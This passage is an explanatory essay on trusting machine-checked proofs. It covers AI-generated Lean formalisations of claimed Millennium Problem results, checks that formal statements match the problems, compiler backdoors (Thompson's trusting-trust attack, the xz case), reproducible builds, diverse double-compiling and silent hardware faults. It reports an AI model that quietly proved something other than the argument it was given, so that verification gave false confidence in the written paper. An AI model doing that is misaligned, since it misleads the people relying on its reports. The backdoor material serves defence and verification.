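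The agents found their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a separate and less capable model, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying the result in Lean. OpenAI published the code with a 166-page paper, and its documentation specifies the Lean version and points to instructions for checking the theorems with Comparator. An outsider could repeat the check, but still had to compare the Lean statement with the official text. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem if the Lean statement is right, but readers could easily think it also applies to the paper.

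### The paper and the Lean code contain different proofs

The paper was hard to check by reading. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University.

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code doesn't verify the argument in the paper. They first demonstrated the problem on a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean had verified the theorem, but the argument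 they had submitted was still wrong.

They then found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a derivative in a fixed direction and φ is the unknown function. To control the first m derivatives of φ, the paper requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. The paper's argument ends with an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers, where each term shrinks like the inverse third power of the pair's distance from zero. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with the inverse fourth power. In two dimensions, the sum converges for any power above the second, so the paper's stronger estimate looks right, but the Lean code doesn't establish it.

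The second mismatch is in equation 10.19, part of an argument that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds an effect of the pressure using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The bound in Lean also involves how quickly that difference changes in space, and neither bound easily implies the other. To prove its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about a family of integral operators, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and needs an extra derivative to compensate.

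GPT-6 Astra listed each discrepancy about three minutes after the researchers raised their concern, but confirming each one by hand was slow. Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the fact that such a model revises its Lean code until it compiles, and code can compile without following the paper. An error in the paper can even push the model toward a different proof. Translating the finished Lean proof back into English would produce a matching text, but someone would then have to check the translation and compare it with the original argument.

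The study doesn't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but it argues that the Lean check may offer no confidence in the written argument. That is slightly too strong, because knowing that the theorem is true rules out one way for the paper to be wrong. The study also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result applies to a method that must work for every possible text. People can still settle whether one lemma matches one piece of code, as the researchers did twice.

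According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution of the problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Both positions fit the evidence, and together they suggest that the theorem is probably correct but leave the paper unverified. The Lean proof is enough for a mathematician who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper has to check its written proof or settle for the weaker estimate.

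### OpenAI's Yang–Mills claim

On 26 October, OpenAI announced its next Millennium result, on Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. According to its statement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* by Peter Woit of Columbia University, the written proof dates from 9 September and its formalisation was finished on 16 October.

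This time OpenAI published neither the 1,147-page proof nor the Lean code with the announcement. *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that the company asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an independent group to examine the result, and that he recruited Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe and Douglas were especially well placed to compare the formal statement with the problem. Jaffe had written the official problem description with Edward Witten, and Douglas had put another argument from theoretical physics into Lean in *Axioms for physical reasoning* (2026).

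On 10 November the five physicists said they were satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint, they had checked that the formalisation corresponded to the existence part of the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof. This division of work is reasonable, because a person can trust a theorem without understanding its proof if the kernel is sound and the formal statement is right. But the physicists' reading of that statement is then the only part of the verdict that depends on their judgement.

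Woit disputed that reading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless the author also establishes properties of the limit. A compactness argument builds a series of approximations and shows that they stay within bounds, so some selection of them must converge. It doesn't by itself identify the limit. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on stays within bounds, but some parts of it converge to 1 and others to −1. Woit says that OpenAI proved existence only in this weak sense and did not establish the mass gap or anything comparable.

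Woit is a harsh critic of the project. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", but that doesn't answer the objection. The disagreement is about which properties of the limit the Lean theorem includes and whether they are enough for the prize description. A proof-checking kernel can't settle this, because both sides could agree on every line of the code and still disagree about what "exists" should mean.

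The secrecy made such questions harder to examine. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and code appeared together, and outsiders found mismatches within a month. For Yang–Mills, outsiders had no code for two weeks and no paper for about a month. Within hours of the code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations, but an explanation based on the Lean code can't show whether OpenAI's paper contains the same argument.

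Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee released the paper after what it called "a good deal of controversy". He describes its assessments of the pure Yang–Mills material as mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims stated in words. The same announcement had promised a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs, and he calls the committee's assessment of that part highly incomplete. A formal proof about the construction would not make it a completion of the Standard Model.

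### Checking hundreds of statements

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. Many came with Lean code, but Buzzard found that the code doesn't always state the paper's main theorem. Five senior physicists spent about two weeks on one claim, while Business Standard reports that an average result in the release took computing power equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

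If a specialist needed one day to compare the Lean code with the paper for each of the 290 results that had code, the work would take more than a working year. The manuscripts without Lean code would still need a referee to read the whole argument. The specialist would also have to know both the branch of mathematics and Lean. Some of the work may be unnecessary because few people will ever rely on most of the results, but nobody can say in advance which results those are.

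An obscure theorem can also be harder to check than a famous one. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025) began a discussion in which the mathematician Timothy Chow distinguished a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture from one of a lemma in somebody's preprint. Many people know what the conjecture means and may already have written it in Lean. For the lemma, a referee has to work out whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the preprint. Chow thought this would be very hard for an average referee, even with the author's help.

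The advisory group that OpenAI set up had urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used. This information helps people judge what a model can do, but it doesn't show which Lean theorem corresponds to which claim. An author could easily provide a list that links each numbered theorem to its Lean counterpart and marks any differences. Readers would still need to check the list, but they would know which statements to compare.

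### Catching a wrong statement

#### Fixing the statement in advance

Rute recommended writing challenge files for open problems before anyone claims a solution. This stops an author from adjusting the statement to fit whatever the model proved, and it gives others time to find mistakes. Elliot Glazer, another participant, thought that people had already thoroughly scrutinized Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2025, almost a year before Alpöge announced his proof.

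An older formal statement can still be wrong. The Navier–Stokes statement was public before Budden's claim and still had errors in September. Many open problems also need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had more than 4,000 lines of such supporting material in December 2025, and each definition could contain an error. Settling the statement in advance doesn't help with theorems that nobody had thought to state before the model proved them.

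#### Testing the definitions

Programmers test a function on inputs for which they know the answer, and mathematicians can test a definition the same way. In the example above, 6 should be perfect, but trying to prove `IsPerfect 6` exposes the error because the divisors add up to 12. For a fluid, useful tests include proving that a motionless fluid with no force acting on it counts as a solution, and that the definition excludes solutions on an empty region. The maintainers of the Millennium collection now keep compiled checks of this kind next to their statements.

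These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks of, and correct definitions can still appear in a wrong theorem. In the second example, where the author forgets "greater than N", every test of the definition would pass. Another good test is to attack the whole statement, as Olšák did. If a few lines of automation can prove or refute the formal statement of a famous open problem, that statement is almost certainly wrong. Failing to find such a shortcut is weaker evidence that the statement is right, especially if the attempt was brief.

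#### Formalising the statement twice

Two teams can write the formal statement separately and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. This takes far less work than two complete formalisations, because only the definitions and the statement have to be written twice.

Comparing the teams' complete theorem statements is informative only while both are unproved. Once both are proved, showing that they are equivalent is trivial, because any two true statements are equivalent, even unrelated ones like "2 + 2 = 4" and "7 is prime". The teams should therefore compare their definitions for every possible input. If one team uses `divisors` and the other `properDivisors`, they will find that their definitions disagree about 6.

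A proof of equivalence can't reveal a mistake that both teams made. If both read "existence" in the Yang–Mills problem in the weak sense, they would produce two equivalent statements and gain false confidence. They might also both rely on the same faulty definition in Mathlib. The experiments with N-version programming give good reason to expect shared misreadings, particularly if both teams use language models. Having one team work in Isabelle instead of Lean would help, because that team would have to use a different library, but proving the two statements equivalent would then require translating one of them.

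#### Reading by experts

With all these methods, someone still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses what people care about. The best person to judge this knows both the subject and the proof assistant, and few people know both. Glazer gave the example of a referee reviewing a paper that relies on Lean to prove one technical lemma. The referee may not know what still needs checking, and Glazer thought the best available advice was to consult a Lean expert.

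Authors can make the statement easier to read by keeping it short, using standard library definitions, and putting the statement and definitions in a separate file from the proof. For the Yang–Mills claim, a reader should be able to see which properties of the limit the theorem includes without searching a million lines. An expert can still overlook something, so it is better to have several people read the statement separately and to publish what each of them checked.

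### Verified programs and missing specifications

For a program, the specification is the counterpart of the formal statement. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, the verified version of the compression library zlib mentioned earlier. One of its main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original data.

A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The project's other proofs covered the compression format and its checksums, but not the part of the program that reads ZIP archives.

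In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported the results of a Claude agent's tests of the program. The agent had not been told that the program was verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times. Besides the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, they found a fault in the archive reader. A 156-byte ZIP file could declare that it contained several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, and the archive reader would try to allocate that much memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program first checks the declared size against the actual file.

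The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, which is strong evidence that the proofs were worth having. Both faults were outside what the proofs covered, but they require different remedies. Better theorems about lean-zip would not have removed the overflow, because it was in the runtime. The archive reader needed a specification for files with a false size, and someone first had to think of that case. Fuzzing could find the crash without a specification, because a crash is a failure whatever the program was meant to do. If the archive reader had returned the wrong file without crashing, the fuzzers would have needed a description of the correct output to detect the error.

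## Reproducible builds and cross-checked compilers

The theorems about lean-zip describe its source code, but its users run a compiled program. Proof checkers have the same gap between source and program. Experts can read the several thousand lines of C++ in Lean's kernel, but most people run a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler made from that code. According to Lean's *Supported Platforms*, the project's own servers build and test the binaries for the main platforms, and users install them with a program called elan. Kyle Miller, who works on Lean, told a newcomer in 2024 that people usually build Lean from source only to develop Lean itself. Reading the source would not reveal a change that someone made to the binary or that the compiler introduced.

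### A flaw that appears in no source file

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), that a compiler can insert a flaw that does not appear even in the compiler's own source code. The idea came from a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

Thompson began with a harmless example. The C compiler is written in C, so an older copy compiles each new version. Suppose its developers want to let programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, which has character code 11. The old compiler doesn't accept `\v`, so they first write the number 11 in the source and compile that. The resulting compiler accepts `\v`, so they can then replace the 11 with `\v`. The source no longer contains the number, but each compiler passes it on to the next.

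Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He made the compiler recognise the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and compile it so that it also accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added code that recognised the compiler's own source and put both additions into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted the additions from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source produced a compiler with the backdoor.

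A similar compiler could recognise the function in Lean's kernel that compares two types and make it return "equal" whenever one of them contained a particular 40-digit number. Someone who knew the number could prove `False`. The kernel would still check ordinary proofs correctly, and it would almost certainly pass every test in the Lean Kernel Arena.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His demonstration supports the narrower claim that reading source code cannot rule out a flaw in the binary. It is not evidence that any compiler in use today has such a flaw, and none of the false Lean proofs described above relied on one. The attack must also keep recognising its targets as their source changes. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls this fragility, but points out that an attacker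 could compensate by attacking several places at once.

Accounts differ on how well Thompson's own backdoor stayed hidden. Wheeler writes that Thompson used it successfully on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody detected it. An online collection of notes, *Trusting Trust*, reports that someone noticed the compiler growing by one byte each time it compiled itself.

### Building the same program twice

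An attacker can tamper with a binary more simply by breaking into the server that builds it or bribing someone who runs the server. Reproducible builds make this tampering detectable. Volunteers build the program themselves from the same source, with the same tools and instructions, and should get a bit-for-bit identical file. They then compare its hash with the hash of the official binary. In practice, any change to a file gives a different hash, so a match means that any tampering by the official server must also have happened on the volunteers' computers.

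Most software needs some work before this is possible. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, names timestamps as by far the most common obstacle. Many tools write the current date into their output, so two builds differ even if they start a second apart. The next most common is the build path, the folder where the build took place, which compilers often record to help with debugging. A build can also depend on the time zone, or on the order in which the computer lists the files in a folder. If several processor cores share the work, a tool may write the results in whatever order the cores finish. Some programs also put random bytes into their binaries.

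The repairs are simple once someone has found the cause. The tool can use the date of the last change to the source instead of today's date, sort the files before processing them, or replace the folder's name with a fixed one. Finding all the causes is harder. Reproducible Builds (2026), the monthly report of the project behind much of this work, describes two tools that help. Disorderfs makes the file system behave unpredictably to expose any hidden dependence on its behavior, and diffoscope shows where two files differ. By May 2026, according to Levsen, developers had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs in Debian, a large Linux distribution, and had 262 patches waiting.

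### How much of Debian is reproducible

Debian's servers record the exact versions of the tools used to build each package. A program called rebuilderd recreates that environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors matched in forky, the version of Debian then in development. For trixie, the current stable version, the figure was 95.6%. Levsen runs the main rebuilding service and asked others to set up their own so that people would not have to put all their trust in him. Five or six services were checking Debian by then.

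A second test varies the conditions between two builds. Reproducible Builds reports a result of 95.4% for forky. This test is harder to pass and helps developers find bugs, but the comparison with the distributed files is more useful for checking whether a particular binary is genuine.

Debian also changed its rules in May 2026, when Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a package out of the next release if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and Gevers added that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

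Results for other software collections vary widely. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from snapshots of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% were identical, depending on the snapshot, and the share tended to rise over time. A study of popular Python packages, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026, found that only 15.4% of the rebuilds by one tool and 19.1% of those by another were identical to the published files. The researchers wrote a program that ignores differences classified as harmless under its rules, which raised the figures to 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Anyone who relies on the higher figures also has to trust those rules.

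A build can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps from the F-Droid store, all of which F-Droid had once reproduced. The researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the original set could still be reproduced. Most failures occurred because software the app needed had disappeared. Anyone who wants a proof to remain checkable years later should therefore archive the checker's tools along with its source.

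### What the xz backdoor got past

In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to his computer were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. An attacker using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project. The attacker hid malicious code in files that looked like test data and added a build script that extracted this code and inserted it into the library. That script was in the archive that distributions download to build xz, but not in the public repository where developers review changes.

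Reproducible builds would not have stopped this attack. Anyone who built the library from that archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoor, and the matching hashes would have confirmed only that the binary came from the malicious archive. Levsen points out that insecure software stays insecure even when built reproducibly.

Comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script. VCAligner, a tool that Reproducible Builds describes in the July report, automates this comparison for Python packages by working out which version in the repository each release came from. On 2,984 packages, it left auditors with under 65,000 changes to examine, compared with 10.3 million under the usual method of relying on version labels. But an attacker with a maintainer's rights can put everything in the repository and hope that no reviewer notices, as Jia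 Tan did with the test files.

The day after the xz backdoor became public, Henrik Böving told Lean users that an "xz type of attack" was possible against Mathlib too. Anyone allowed to change its main branch could add malware that would run on the computers of everyone who downloaded the update. He thought Mathlib was only as secure as its least careful maintainer.

### Compiling a compiler with its rival

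Rebuilding also fails to catch Thompson's attack, because all the rebuilders use the same compiler. If that compiler has a hidden flaw, they will all produce the same flawed binary. David A. Wheeler's dissertation develops diverse double-compiling, a test for this situation, from an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998.

Call the suspect compiler's binary A and its source s. The test requires a second compiler, T, that can compile s. In the usual case, where A was built from s by an earlier copy of itself, there are three steps:

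1. Compile s with T. Call the resulting compiler B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will look very different from A, because T and A translate programs into machine code in different ways. But B comes from the same source as A, so it should do the same things when it runs. An uncompromised A would compile s into a copy of itself, so C, the output when B compiles s, should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, T should not insert that backdoor into B, so C will lack it and won't match A.

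| Step | If A is honest | If A has a self-copying backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Compile s with A | Gives A | Gives A, because the backdoor copies itself |
| Compile s with T | Gives B, without a backdoor | Gives B, without a backdoor |
| Compile s with B | Gives a file identical to A | Gives a clean file that differs from A |

Wheeler recommends the preliminary check in the first row of the table. It shows whether the tester has the right source, settings and libraries, but it can't expose the backdoor. Wheeler found that many organisations could not reproduce their own compilers because they hadn't recorded enough of this information.

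The test works only if the compiler that s describes is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. T must also interpret s the way its authors intended, including any non-standard language features they used. T may be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way, but it must not contain a flaw that affects this test. The tester also has to trust the computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files.

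Wheeler proved, using an automated prover, that A corresponds to its source if these assumptions hold and the files match. This doesn't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it may come from a backdoor, a missed timestamp or an ordinary bug in T.

Wheeler tried the method on four compilers: tcc, a small C compiler; two small Lisp compilers, one deliberately corrupted; and GCC, the widely used industrial compiler. The method exposed the corrupted one. The work on tcc also revealed a defect in how it handled 8-bit values. GCC was much harder to test. Wheeler recalls many attempts that he and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, thought should have worked but didn't. One obstacle was an obsolete way of calling a standard Unix tool. These tests show that the method works on a real compiler, but also why few people use it routinely.

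An attacker who knows about the test has to corrupt A and every other compiler that anyone might use as T, which is difficult if the compilers have separate histories. But if A or one of its ancestors compiled T, a flaw designed to recognise T's source could have spread to T. A compiler proven correct, such as CakeML's, would be a good choice for T if it could compile the language s is written in. Another way to get a T with a clean history is to build one from almost nothing.

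### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrapping projects begin with a program small enough for a person to check by hand, and use it to build larger and larger tools, up to a modern compiler. The most developed of these chains begins with hex0, which turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. For example, the text "C3" becomes the one-byte PC processor instruction for returning from a function. When the Linux distribution GNU Guix adopted this chain in 2023, its hex0 was 357 bytes long. A reader with the processor's manual can look up every instruction. The chain also starts with kaem, a second small program that runs the build commands in order.

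Hex0 builds hex1, which adds simple labels so that programmers don't have to work out every address themselves. Hex1 builds hex2, which builds a simple assembler, and the assembler builds a compiler for a small part of the C language. That compiler builds M2-Planet, a better C compiler that can compile itself. *bootstrapping journey*, which describes one version of the chain, lists hex2 at about 10 kilobytes and M2-Planet at about 80 kilobytes. Later stages build tcc and then a series of GCC versions.

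In *bootstrap stage 05*, a separate project of the same kind, building a home-made C compiler and a slightly modified tcc takes only about 25 seconds on its author's machine. People need much longer to read the source of every stage, because although the early stages are short, GCC has millions of lines. A chain of this kind removes the need to trust an old binary, but people still have to review the source code, and the operating system and processor that run the first tools could still interfere.

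### How Lean builds itself

Lean's developers wrote most of Lean in Lean, so they need a working copy of Lean to build the next version. They keep one in the `stage0` folder of Lean's repository, as C code that an earlier version of Lean generated. According to Lean's bootstrapping guide, a C compiler turns this code into a working Lean, called stage 0. Stage 0 translates the current Lean source into new C code. The C compiler then combines the new code with the parts of Lean written in C++, including the kernel, to produce stage 1. Stage 1 can build stage 2 in the same way, and stage 2 can build stage 3, which should be identical to stage 2.

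Comparing the last two stages is a good way to catch accidental errors, but a flaw that copies itself would appear in both. Wheeler's preliminary check has the same weakness. The guide treats stage 0 as equivalent to a downloaded binary. The stage 0 files are technically readable, but a program generated them, and a reviewer would find it hard to spot a malicious change.

The kernel is less exposed, because people write its C++ source by hand and others can review it. But the generated code runs in the same program, passes declarations to the kernel, and reports the outcome to the user, so a flaw in that code could also cause a false acceptance. Comparator and lean4export are also Lean programs and depend on the same compiler.

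As a precaution, the developers normally have an automated system update the stored C files, and the repository's checks should block contributors from changing them through the usual route. An outsider could also check an update by generating the C files again with the version of Lean from just before it and comparing them with the new ones. Repeating this for every update would be a long but mostly mechanical job, and would eventually lead back to a version whose compiler was not written in Lean.

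Wheeler's method also suggests an easier test of the C compiler. Someone could build stage 0 once with GCC and once with Clang, another widely used compiler, and then have both copies translate Lean's source. The output is C code, so the two sets of files should be identical. This would catch a C compiler that corrupts Lean's translator, but not a flaw already in the stored files or a compiler that changes only the kernel.

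It is unclear whether outsiders can reproduce Lean's official binaries today. According to Lean's guide, stage 3 should match stage 2 on one machine, but the guide gives no procedure for recreating a published release bit for bit. There also appears to be no public rebuilding service for Lean like Debian's. Until there is one, users who don't want to trust the project's build servers have to compile Lean themselves.

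### Downloaded copies of Mathlib

Most people who check a Lean proof also download a compiled copy of Mathlib, because building it takes a long time. The command `lake exe cache get` fetches the files from a shared store. It selects them by a hash of the build inputs, as a 2023 discussion among Lean developers shows, but this hash can't confirm that a file was built from those inputs. Users therefore have to trust the computers that compile Mathlib, the company that stores the files, and whoever holds the secret key needed to upload them (according to instructions from January 2026).

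Lean's documentation for Comparator permits a downloaded cache if the user trusts that nobody has modified it, for example by changing definitions. Changed definitions are the main danger, because Comparator checks everything that the proof uses from Mathlib and would catch a false theorem added to the cache. But if someone changed the definition of `properDivisors` to include the number itself, the corrected statement about odd perfect numbers would again be easy to prove, and the challenge file would still look right to anyone who read it. Comparator would find no mismatch, because the challenge and the solution would take the definition from the same cache.

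Users can avoid this by compiling Mathlib from source, or at least the files that contain the definitions in the theorem's statement. They can also export the definitions as text and compare them with an export from someone who did compile Mathlib. The dozens of people who obtained the same exported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis were in effect doing a reproducible build. Their agreement makes it unlikely that anyone tampered with one person's copy, but if they all downloaded the same Mathlib cache, their agreement is not evidence that the cache was sound.

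### Checkers in unrelated languages

Users who already run a second proof checker can protect themselves against a bad compiler with no extra work by choosing a checker written in a different language. Suppose a C++ compiler has a backdoor that makes Lean's kernel accept a certain false proof. A checker written in Haskell is built with a different compiler, which would need its own backdoor, aimed at a different program, for that checker to accept the same proof. Comparing the checkers is easier than diverse double-compiling, which requires two binaries to match, because the checkers only have to agree on the verdict. The comparison also covers ordinary compiler bugs, which are far more common than backdoors.

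Even checkers that share a design, such as con-leche, con-ron and con-agua, are useful here because they are built with different compilers. Con-agua needs only an assembler, whose output is much easier to compare with the source than a compiler's. However, Thompson warned that an attacker could corrupt an assembler too.

Checkers written in different languages don't always have fully separate compilers. Lean4Lean depends on Lean's own compiler and then on a C compiler. Nanoda depends on the Rust compiler. According to Rust's *What Bootstrapping does*, its developers wrote the first version in OCaml, abandoned that version long ago and now build each new compiler with a slightly older one. The Rust compiler and Clang both use LLVM, a large component, to produce machine code. If someone builds Lean's kernel with Clang and checks the proof again with nanoda, a flaw in LLVM could in principle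 affect both checks. The usual compilers for Haskell and C# don't rely on LLVM, and the Arena lists capable checkers in both languages. Eink0rn, in Haskell, needs 29.5 virtual CPU minutes for Mathlib, slightly less than the official kernel, and tenet, in C#, needs 47.3.

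## Hardware faults and re-running on different machines

A correct and correctly compiled proof checker can still give a wrong verdict if the processor miscalculates. Re-running the check may help, depending on the cause. After a transient bit flip, such as a cosmic ray turning a stored 0 into a 1, the same machine will probably get the right answer next time. A processor with a fault from manufacturing or wear may repeat the mistake, but a healthy chip of the same model won't make it. If the chip's design is wrong, every chip of that model will make the same mistake on the same input.

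Most servers have error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with the data so that it can repair a single flipped bit. This doesn't protect the processor's arithmetic, which can go wrong without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

### How often processors miscalculate

Google and Meta drew attention to the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described faulty processor cores at Google, including one that encrypted data wrongly. Decrypting on the same core restored the original, so a test on that core would have passed, but decrypting on any other machine produced gibberish. Meta traced missing files to a processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. In notes on the Google paper, Reid (2021) puts the rate at both companies at a few bad cores per several thousand machines.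 *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a later figure for Meta of about one machine in 1,000.

Training an AI model can occupy thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so faults that are rare on any one GPU happen regularly. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's count covers only corruption that interrupted training.

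Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, ran a hardware-fault detector inside training jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three caused a visible failure. That is about one incident every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Every incident could be reproduced on the GPU where it first occurred, which points to defective chips rather than cosmic rays. In one case, a single bit in a GPU's memory had flipped and the error correction had missed it. However, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's logic gates and found that most of the resulting errors changed more than one bit.

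Testing a chip before use does not reliably expose a defect. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Some made an error every time they repeated the workload that had exposed them, while others erred as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year. Lei and colleagues found that the manufacturer's own diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines, but all eight had already passed stress tests, so their faults were harder to detect than most. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and went wrong again a month later.

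### OpenAI's unexplained crashes

OpenAI traced some puzzling crashes to a processor of this kind. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 30 June 2026) describes the crashes, which occurred in Rockset, a system that ChatGPT uses to search data. The engineers first ruled out hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then had ChatGPT write a script to sort a year of crash records, and found two separate problems.

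One group of crashes came from a single region and had a clear starting date. The engineers traced it to one physical computer in Microsoft's Azure cloud. InfoQ (2026) adds that the processor was not overheating and had reported no errors. The evidence that the processor was faulty is circumstantial. These crashes stopped when OpenAI removed the computer from service, but several weeks of stress testing did not reproduce the fault. The other crashes came from an 18-year-old bug in a widely used software library.

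The faulty computer had hosted several virtual machines, which look like separate computers to the people who rent them. Someone who repeats a calculation on a second rented machine may therefore be using the same processor.

### When every chip has the same error

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed inconsistent results in his work on prime numbers after he started using a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor. Intel had left five entries out of a table that the chip used for division. A Pentium calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel estimated that only one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong, but it eventually set aside $475 million, mainly to replace chips. Re-running Nicely's calculations on a second Pentium would have reproduced the errors, while Intel's previous model gave the right results.

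Suppose that one machine in a thousand is defective and always gets a particular calculation wrong. Suppose also that there is a one in 100,000 chance that the processor's design has an error that affects this calculation. If the defects are independent and different designs have no errors in common, the chances are:

| Machines used | Chance that every run is wrong, per million |
|---|---|
| One | 1,010 |
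| Two of the same model | 11 |
| Three of the same model | 10 |
| Two of different designs | 1 |

Re-running a computation on a second machine removes almost all the risk from defects in individual machines. A third machine of the same model adds very little, because all three share any design error. A wrong specification similarly limits the value of adding more verification channels that rely on it.

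Repeating a calculation on another physical machine is enough to guard against bit flips and defects in individual machines. Using a different architecture also guards against design errors, which affect every chip of a given model. This is worth doing if many later results will depend on the answer, or if the author is trying to get a false claim accepted. Such an author can't know which of a stranger's machines is defective, but can look up a published design error and choose an input that triggers it.

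### Different processors in one aircraft

Aircraft designers have to plan for design errors because a pilot can't wait for someone to find out why two computers disagree. The Boeing 777 has three main flight control computers, each with one processor from AMD, one from Motorola and one from Intel. Three different compilers translate the same source code for these processors. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight control computer with different processors and different software.

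This protection is expensive. The manufacturer has to test several combinations of processor and compiler and keep spare parts for all of them for decades. The processors run at different speeds, so engineers must also synchronise them and decide how large a difference between their outputs is harmless. Boeing originally planned to have three teams write the 777's software separately. That plan failed because the teams needed so many clarifications of the requirements that they were no longer independent. The three processors therefore protect against errors in the chips and compilers, but not against a mistake in the common source code.

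### Proof checks on a second architecture

A proof check is much easier to repeat on a different processor. The checker compares symbols and whole numbers, so every correctly working processor should give the same result. Someone could check a proof on a PC with an Intel processor and again on a recent Apple laptop, whose processor has a different designer and instruction set. A very large proof may need a rented server, but cloud companies offer both kinds of processor.

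It makes sense to change the checker along with the machine. Running Lean's kernel on the PC and nanoda on the laptop takes no more runs than running the same program on both, and it also protects against kernel bugs. If the two disagree, the user can swap the programs to find out whether the checker or the machine is responsible. None of the false Lean proofs described earlier depended on a hardware fault, so if only one can be changed, the checker is the better choice.

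### Why the order of addition matters

Claims about AI models are harder to check this way, because two healthy machines can get different results from the same calculation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of a blog post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A computer usually keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ in the first line leaves 10²⁰ unchanged. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 is kept.

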